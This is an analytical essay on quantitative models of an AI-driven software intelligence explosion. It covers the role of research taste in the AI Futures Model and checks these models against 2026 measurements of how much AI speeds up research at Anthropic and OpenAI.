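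The reproduction number can also describe a group of companies. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each gain at one leads to a gain 0.3 times as large at the other. The combined number is 1.1, so progress across the pair amplifies itself, even though neither laboratory could sustain it alone. Capability in this sense is a property of a research system that includes people, chips and competitors, rather than of one machine.

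A local coordinate is a sound basis for asking whether progress is amplifying itself now, but a weaker one for forecasting where progress ends. Burtsev's scenarios place human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1. Moving from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Burtsev presents these values as illustrations, not estimates, but the scenarios use one coordinate from present systems to superintelligence. This requires the set of tasks to remain a good measure of research ability throughout, which the definition does not guarantee.

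### How the models meet the four requirements

These models rely on different assumptions to meet the four requirements for an explosion:

| Model | Ranking | Units | Self-application | Sufficient return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | One order of tasks by effective compute | Operations with 2020 software | An assumed curve from effective compute to research tasks | Extrapolated from past research spending |
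| GATE | One order of tasks by complexity | Operations with base-year software | Indirect, through economic output and investment | Depends on the values a user enters |
| Tadepalli | One technology level behind both margins | Not needed, because only ratios of exponents matter | Two assumed power laws | Two conditions, both met in 49% of draws |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One narrow and one broad capability | Depend on the chosen measures | Narrow capability only | An extra term for broad capability |
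| Burtsev | Average cost over a fixed set of tasks | Proportional savings in cost | Gains that survive the development process | Reproduction number above one, not yet estimated |

Tadepalli comes closest to eliminating the need for a measure of intelligence, but still uses a single number, A. The value of A determines how many tasks a system can do and how efficiently, and therefore how fast A itself grows. Effective compute plays the same role in Davidson's curve.

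Researchers could test this assumption with Anthropic's catalogue of 378 categories if the company published each category's rating over time. If tasks lie on one line, successive models should automate them in roughly the same order, including models from companies with different training methods. If one company's models automated experiment design early and another's automated it late, a single level of technology could not predict the share of research that either company's AI can do.

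## Modelling research taste as its own variable

In Tadepalli's model, enough mediocre research plans can add up to one excellent plan. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, avoids this by giving *research taste* its own variable. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results.

The argument for adding taste starts from the limit on how many experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and usually learns something useful from ten of them. With twice as many programmers, it could prepare experiments faster but still run only 100. If its researchers chose experiments well enough to learn something useful from twenty, they would double its output with the same chips. The modellers therefore expect better taste to be the main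 driver of any software intelligence explosion. They also consider taste a more natural unit than parallel copies, into which Davidson and Houlden convert every gain.

### From coding to software progress

The model replaced an earlier one that the group built for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The earlier model centred on a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does a leading company's coding far faster than its best engineer. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* left research taste out of the definition, although two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the taste of a median researcher. To forecast what came next, the group listed later milestones, guessed how long human researchers would need to reach each one, and shortened these times by the speed-up it expected from AI. One of these guesses gave returns to software research, *r*, of between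 1.56 and 2.77, so each doubling of research speed took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

The 2025 model replaces the milestones with a loop of five steps:

1. As effective compute (E) rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve. It also becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine *experiment throughput*, X, which is how much experimental work the company gets through. Neither can fully replace the other.
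3. Research effort is taste multiplied by throughput: R = T × X.
4. Software efficiency (S) grows according to dS/dt = R S<sup>1−β</sup>, leaving out a constant.
5. Better software raises effective compute, and the new value determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is.

The second step limits how much coders can achieve. To allow for duplicated work, the model takes the square root of coding labour before combining it with compute. If compute has a weight of 0.6, an illustrative value, the median settings imply that 100 times as much coding labour raises throughput only 2.3-fold, and an unlimited amount raises it 27-fold. The authors are very unsure of this ceiling, and their 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 201. Taste has no such ceiling in the third step, where doubling it always doubles research effort.

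The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute it takes to reach an *automated coder*, an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December version extrapolated METR's time horizon to a length that seemed sufficient. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one author's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

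*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two other ways to estimate the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. It also adds to the model the training run that turns better software into a better AI system. The time this training takes makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Putting taste in numbers

The model measures taste as value per experiment, relative to a median researcher at a leading AI company. A researcher with a taste of 2 learns as much from one experiment as the median researcher does from two. In principle, this gives taste a clearer unit than intelligence has.

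In the model, taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7, which makes that factor about 1.53. AI systems replace the researchers they overtake, starting with the weakest, and the company's taste is the average of those who remain. Replacing everyone with AI at the 99.9th percentile would make research about 3.4 times as productive.

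The averaging probably understates the value of the best people. One reader pointed out that these people can set directions for everyone else, so their influence may be much larger than their share of the staff. The authors agreed that a different average might be better, and said the model also leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other.

The lognormal scale has some support within the human range. In a survey with 12 responses, the gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the profession as across its upper half. The authors advise taking the survey "with a huge grain of salt". It also can't test the scale above the best humans, which is the range that matters most for an explosion. The model's "superintelligent AI researcher" is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, or about nine standard deviations above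 the median. On the lognormal scale, its taste would be about 50, meaning that it would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as a typical researcher's. Nobody has seen anyone choose experiments that good, and there may not be any to choose. The model does slow the growth of taste as taste approaches an assumed limit.

For AI systems, the number of standard deviations above the human median rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Because each standard deviation multiplies taste by a fixed factor, taste is then a power of effective compute:

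T = *k* E<sup>m</sup>

The exponent *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. One standard deviation is about 0.61 doublings of taste, so an AI system that gains 0.4 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute has an *m* of about 0.25.

### When taste alone drives takeoff

To see whether taste could drive an explosion by itself, hold training compute, experiment compute and coding labour fixed. Throughput X is then constant, and effective compute rises only through software. Research effort is therefore proportional to S<sup>m</sup>. Substituting this into the equation for software and dividing by S gives

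growth rate of S = constant × S<sup>m−β</sup>

Growth therefore accelerates if *m* > β, a case the authors call a "taste-only singularity".

In the general growth equation, the condition was λε > β, where ε measured how strongly research effort responds to software. Here *m* takes the place of ε, and λ is 1 because the model applies its penalty for duplicated work inside X, before multiplying by taste. The feedback loop is the same as before, except that better software speeds up research through better choices instead of extra copies.

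With Lifland's median settings in December, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so taste alone does not produce an explosion. Taste doubles each time software improves by a factor of 2<sup>1/m</sup>, or about 16, and each doubling takes 2<sup>β/m − 1</sup>, or about 1.2, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings, slightly more than the distance from the best human to the superintelligent researcher, take about 32 months. If each doubling instead took 0.7 times as long as the last, the ratio from the AI 2027 model, the four would take 15 months.

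Lifland ran many simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random each time. In 38 per cent of them, *m* was greater than β. In 17 per cent, the acceleration was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model. That share rose to 35 per cent among simulations in which full coding automation arrived in 2027, partly because the authors assume that coding and taste tend to improve quickly together.

Superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder in 26 per cent of simulations and within three years in 43 per cent, but the median is about five years. In some simulations, the explosion stalls until the company gets more compute. Others reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only explosion, because the full model also includes growing compute and some further gains from coding. Lifland's own median, which allows for factors outside the model such as automated chip research,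 was two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was one and a half.

### Is taste a second variable?

Taste has its own scale and its own effect on research, but effective compute completely determines its level, so two companies with the same effective compute must have AI systems with the same taste. Effective compute also completely determines coding ability, so a single quantity drives both skills in the model. Tadepalli's model similarly has a single level of technology underlying both capability and efficiency.

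Modelling taste separately still changes the forecast, because coding gains lose their value when experiments are scarce and taste gains do not. It also lets forecasters express disagreement about taste as a number. But the model can't represent a laboratory that is far ahead in coding and stuck on taste unless someone changes the formula that links taste to effective compute.

In online discussion of the model, one of its authors said the team would like to interpret effective compute as abstract "capability". A reader suggested replacing effective compute in the model's causal diagram with "general capabilities", which would determine both the time horizon and the speed of research. The reader wanted to separate evidence about capability from evidence about the time horizon. The proposal also makes explicit the model's assumption that a single general capability determines how well AI improves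 AI, and this capability is very close to intelligence in Good's argument.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as the one number that determines how capable an AI system is. The model's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. Inside the model, however, the index is only the logarithm of effective compute, rescaled to match the current score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. The change gives readers a more familiar number, but the model still measures capability along one dimension.

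Another reader of the December model proposed a more independent kind of taste. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and researchers learn them by seeing how experiments turn out. It also loses value as the field moves on to methods and scales where the old rules no longer hold. A simple equation for this is

dT/dt = *g*X − *d*T

where *g* is how much a researcher learns from each experiment and *d* is how quickly old lessons become obsolete. If X is fixed, taste settles at *g*X/*d* and stops growing. More effective compute helps only if it makes AI systems learn more from each experiment, and faster progress could even hurt by making lessons obsolete sooner. A model of this kind would need both S and T to describe the state of research, since two laboratories with equally good software could have had very different amounts of experience.

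METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, instead drops taste altogether. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and he ignores superhuman taste. Research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations because of automation and growing compute. The model therefore suggests that AI could transform research without superhuman taste. But Kwa doesn't use it to forecast takeoff beyond the first superhuman researchers, where superhuman taste might make progress much faster.

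### Does taste improve with general capability?

Tying research taste to effective compute is a reasonable simplification if taste rises with general capability. But if taste requires separate training, a laboratory could raise effective compute for years without improving taste much. Researchers have begun to test which is true, but they disagree about what counts as good taste.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which the judgements were fairly clear. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with 77 per cent of the choices. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model, agreed with 60 per cent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, did little better than guessing.

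These results are weak evidence against a tight link between taste and general capability. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result could be close to chance. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals written for different questions. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might have changed both sets of judgements.

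Halstead, however, has mentioned unpublished tests by P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 showed about as much taste as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The same model seems to be guessing on the test that uses human preferences. One explanation is that AI has learned to predict experiments with measurable results but not to judge which questions matter. Another is that the human preferences are a poor standard.

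In METR's November 2026 assessment, Kinniment and colleagues found a similar divide between checkable tasks and those that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks AI can complete kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

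The strongest evidence that taste responds to its own training comes from the social sciences. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced published papers to short descriptions of their question and theory. They then asked people and models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. For papers on management, the results were:

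| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading reasoning models | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Small model trained on 4,479 examples | 59.2% |

The small model had 4 billion parameters. Three other models with the same kind of training, including the much larger GPT-4.1, scored at least 55 per cent, but no higher than the small model. Once the models had the right examples, extra size hardly helped on this test, though larger models coped better with unfamiliar fields and formats. Longer reasoning did not improve GPT-5.5's accuracy in any of the eight fields that Gong and colleagues studied.

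On this test, a model with far less effective compute has better taste than the leading models, which contradicts a one-to-one link between effective compute and taste. But predicting a journal's prestige is different from choosing an experiment that will improve an AI system. The test also includes ideas that researchers had already turned into published papers, and its fields are far from machine learning. The result mainly shows that general training can leave a skill of judgement undeveloped even when a little specialised training would bring it out. If that is also true of AI research, taste could jump after a laboratory collects the right data, instead of rising smoothly with effective compute.

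*TastyBench* instead asks models to predict which papers will gain citations fastest. It treats this speed as a sign of how much a paper helped other researchers, which avoids the cost of expert judges. Gong and colleagues object to measuring taste by citations because citations also depend on a journal's prestige and the authors' connections.

A test closer to the model's definition would give several AI systems and people the same coding help and budget for experiments, then compare how much each improves an AI system. Repeating the test with AI systems at different levels of effective compute would give a direct estimate of *m*. It would be expensive, and the choices that work best on a small budget might differ from those that matter in a full-scale training run.

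### How much rests on the slope

Without such a test, the authors estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This estimate can fairly be called guesswork, since progress on exams or coding contests may be a poor guide to progress in choosing experiments. The time from automated coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to this rate of improvement.

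The authors express it as the number of standard deviations that AI taste gains per year of progress at the recent pace. The August update raised Lifland's median from 2.1 to 2.3, partly because of the unpublished P-Zero tests. The next table converts each author's median into *m*, on the assumption that the earlier 2.1 corresponds to the December value of 0.248, with β and everything else held fixed.

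| Author | Gain per year, in standard deviations | Taste of a top researcher | *m* | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | about 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

If a top researcher has a taste of 4, the threshold is a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations a year. Three people who built the same model and discussed the same evidence chose values on both sides of that threshold. The differences between their values are small compared with the uncertainty about AI taste.

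The slope could also be much lower for one part of taste than for another. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full scale, which laboratories can check and therefore train. The second is judging whether the measured gain reflects anything of real value, which is harder to check. In the basic version of the model, the first skill improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace and the second by 0.5, and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve by 3, it arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027. The value of 0.5 is as much a guess as the value of 3.

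The authors describe many of the parameters as intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when takeoff will begin. They argue that people who forecast by intuition make the same guesses without stating them, whereas anyone can change the numbers on the model's website and see how the results change. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on taste even more directly. It extended the recent growth of AI taste in a straight line, which gave a date of July or September 2027 for AI that can replace the best human researchers. This calculation is much simpler than the full model but depends just as heavily on the slope.

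## Checking the models against measured research speed-ups

Every takeoff model with a feedback loop needs a value for ε, the percentage by which research effort rises when software gets 1 per cent better. Modellers have mostly guessed this value. In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much their systems help with research, which makes a first check of those guesses possible.

### The 15 per cent threshold

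Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three factors:

r × p × 6.5 > 1

- *r* is the returns to software research. They set it to 1, on the assumption that software efficiency (S) and research effort (R) both triple each year.
- *p* is the proportional rise in research effort when AI systems gain one point on Epoch's capability index.
- 6.5 is the number of points the index gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Doubling software efficiency therefore adds 4.5 points.

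Nobody has measured *p* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Gaining one point takes software about 15 per cent better, and with *r* at 1 this takes about 15 per cent more cumulative research effort. If the better system adds more than that to research effort, the next point comes sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it raised research productivity by 15 per cent. (These percentages are differences in natural logarithms. The exact figure is 17 per cent.)

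The estimate of the actual value of *p* comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not show conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the speed-up rose from one to four over 16 points, *p* is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, which means the speed-up grew by about 9 per cent per point.

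The product of the three factors is then 0.56, so progress would not keep accelerating without outside help. Other speed-ups over the same 16 points give:

| Speed-up | Basis | *p* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Low end of METR's survey of technical workers | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2 | High end of that survey | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 11.7 | Needed to meet the condition | 0.15 | 1 |

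Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only labour, while *p* includes experiments as well. If labour and experiments have equal weight, four times the labour only doubles research effort, and *p* falls to 4 per cent.

### Which inputs could reverse the result

The weakest input is *p*, partly because an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last six of the 16 points, the recent value of *p* would be 0.23, well above the threshold.

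Cunningham and colleagues also describe an indirect way to estimate *p*. Older studies of training and inference suggest that one index point is worth the same to AI researchers as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of research spending gives *p*. At 30 per cent, inference would have to make up more than half of research spending to meet the condition, but at 15 per cent no share would be large enough. No laboratory has published the share of its research spending that goes to inference.

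The other two factors look firmer, but they depend on each other. The growth of S appears in both, and it cancels out of their product:

r × 6.5 = index points that software adds per year / growth rate of research effort

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If research effort tripled each year (a growth rate of 1.1) and software accounted for all 14 points, the threshold for *p* would be 8 per cent, and the estimate of 9 per cent would exceed it. A tripling of software efficiency and a 4.5-fold rise in training compute would instead imply that software accounted for only 42 per cent of the points, which would raise the threshold to 19 per cent. Companies have published little about training compute since 2024, so outsiders cannot tell which threshold is closer to the truth.

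A forecaster can therefore test the loop without measuring software efficiency, but only by assuming that the capability index measures both what research produces and what makes AI useful for research.

### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

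Adding the agents' hours to human hours in a growth equation would make the workforce 4.1 times as large. This would be wrong, because over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not have caused the increase.

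Success rates are closer to what a takeoff model needs. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) came out in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

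The rates also differed by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

### Do uneven results fit one variable?

A model with a single capability variable predicts that success rates on different tasks rise together as capability grows. The rates can still differ, since monitoring may be easier than writing serving code. In the formula behind the capability index, if all tasks have the same steepness, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

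The figures by task length roughly pass this test. The odds of success on the shorter tasks rose 2.9-fold between March and October. The same increase in the odds on the longer tasks would have raised their success rate from 13 to 30 per cent, while OpenAI estimates 35 per cent. Changes in the tasks that researchers chose to delegate could easily account for the difference.

One snapshot of monitoring and serving code allows a prediction, though it cannot show whether a single variable is enough. If the odds of success rise another 2.9-fold, success should reach about 91 per cent for monitoring and 49 per cent for serving code. If serving code stayed near 25 per cent while monitoring improved as predicted, a single variable would not be enough.

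Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models arrived, and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, training raised some abilities much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar contrast within AI research. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

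OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. That small share is weaker evidence about ability, because researchers may prefer to do their own planning even where an agent could help.

### Anthropic's doubling

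Anthropic has published the trend of its capability index, which rose 13.6 points a year through Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, and Opus 4.7, a later release, scored 1.0 point above it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine the index trend but not the main grounds for attributing the speed-up to AI.

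Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling to how much faster researchers must be working:

1. If physical compute and software used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and physical compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
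2. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't accelerate, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging for the one-variable model, but it isn't a strict test because Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain. The calculation assumes that AI makes each researcher faster. If AI instead acted like extra staff working in parallel, duplicated work would raise the requirement. With the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, the second step would give 10 to 39 times instead of four to nine.

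The two staff estimates also allow a rough update of *p*. The reported speed-up tripled from 4 to 12 between April and October. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR's trend line for the past year rises 29 points a year, or about 14.5 in six months. Dividing ln 3 by 14.5 gives a *p* of about 8 per cent a point, so the staff's estimates don't show *p* rising towards 15 per cent. But Anthropic's index isn't on the same scale as Epoch's, and the staff may have interpreted the question differently each time.

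In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers the link from capability to research labour much stronger than before. Davidson also argues that the doubling rules out the strictest views of experiment compute as a bottleneck. The earlier formula for substituting mental work for experiments helps to show why. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited mental work can at most double research effort, which is too little for software to improve three times as fast. A bottleneck at a higher level remains possible, and Davidson thinks the evidence on an explosion "could go either way".

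All of this assumes that AI caused the acceleration. nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's doubling came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which had produced a similar doubling at OpenAI a year earlier. Few people credited coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits METR's graph quite well. Only the steeper slope would be evidence of a feedback loop, since a jump could come from training a larger model once. Future scores should help separate these explanations. Growth should stay steady at the new rate if the cause was a one-time change in training method, but the rate should keep rising if there is a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself.

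### The fall in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining loss is a second way to measure the acceleration, because reinforcement learning does not affect it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

More compute, better software or both could have caused this. AI help could be an indirect cause, by improving the software. Mowshowitz says the result could also be an artefact, though he doubts it. He notes that Toby Ord raised the concern and that OpenAI's set of test data is small.

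gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that public information already explains most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used compute that it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

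A rough calculation suggests that unused compute could account for much of the faster fall in loss. At the faster rate, the loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months before it reached GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. With a scaling exponent α of 0.15 and a minimum loss of 0.5, that fall corresponds to about 12 times the effective compute. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's stock grew at that rate for two years while its training runs stayed the same size, it would have enough spare capacity for a run 11 times as large. The minimum loss is a guess, though. With a minimum of 0.3, the same fall corresponds to less than five times the effective compute, and with a minimum of 0.6, it corresponds to 38 times.

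OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing how many operations each pretraining run used. Dividing effective compute by that number would give software's contribution. OpenAI could check the result without relying on an assumed curve by training a model with 2024 methods at 2026 scale. To separate AI help from a backlog of human research, it would also need to date each improvement in its new training method and record who or what found it. The coding agents of 2026 may have contributed little to improvements that researchers discovered in 2024 but first used in 2026.

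### Measurements that would separate the models

Testing the models requires a measure of research output that remains valid when AI changes how people work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that the share of work done by AI isn't such a measure, because companies with AI take on different work, including code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Writing in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this only that individual researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive. A better measure would be how far a team reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

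Laboratories could also learn with little effort whether a shortage of experiments will limit the gains from extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Doubling may be too small a change. If labour and compute have equal weight, twice the researchers raise research effort by 41 per cent when the elasticity of substitution is 1 and by 33 per cent when it is 0.5, and few managers could distinguish between the two. With ten times the researchers, the increases are 216 and 82 per cent.

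Cunningham and colleagues also ask for estimates of software efficiency at several scales. These would show whether the figure of 6.5, which comes from models with different amounts of training compute, also applies to software.

Anthropic's task catalogue could help to determine how many variables a takeoff model needs by showing whether different companies' AI models master the categories in the same order. Success rates in OpenAI's six phases of research, recorded for each new AI model, would allow the same test.

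A randomised trial would test the link to research output directly. A laboratory could build two systems with the same effective compute, one with a large pretraining run and little reinforcement learning, the other with a smaller pretraining run and much more reinforcement learning. The systems would have to match on the broad definition of effective compute, since GPT-4o and o3 already match on loss and nobody expects them to be equally useful. Each week, the laboratory would randomly assign one of the systems to each research team, then compare how much the teams improved the software with each system. The one-variable model predicts no difference. If weekly output typically varied by about 50 per cent, detecting a 20 per cent difference four times out of five would take roughly 120 team-weeks with each system, which is feasible for a company with several dozen research teams.
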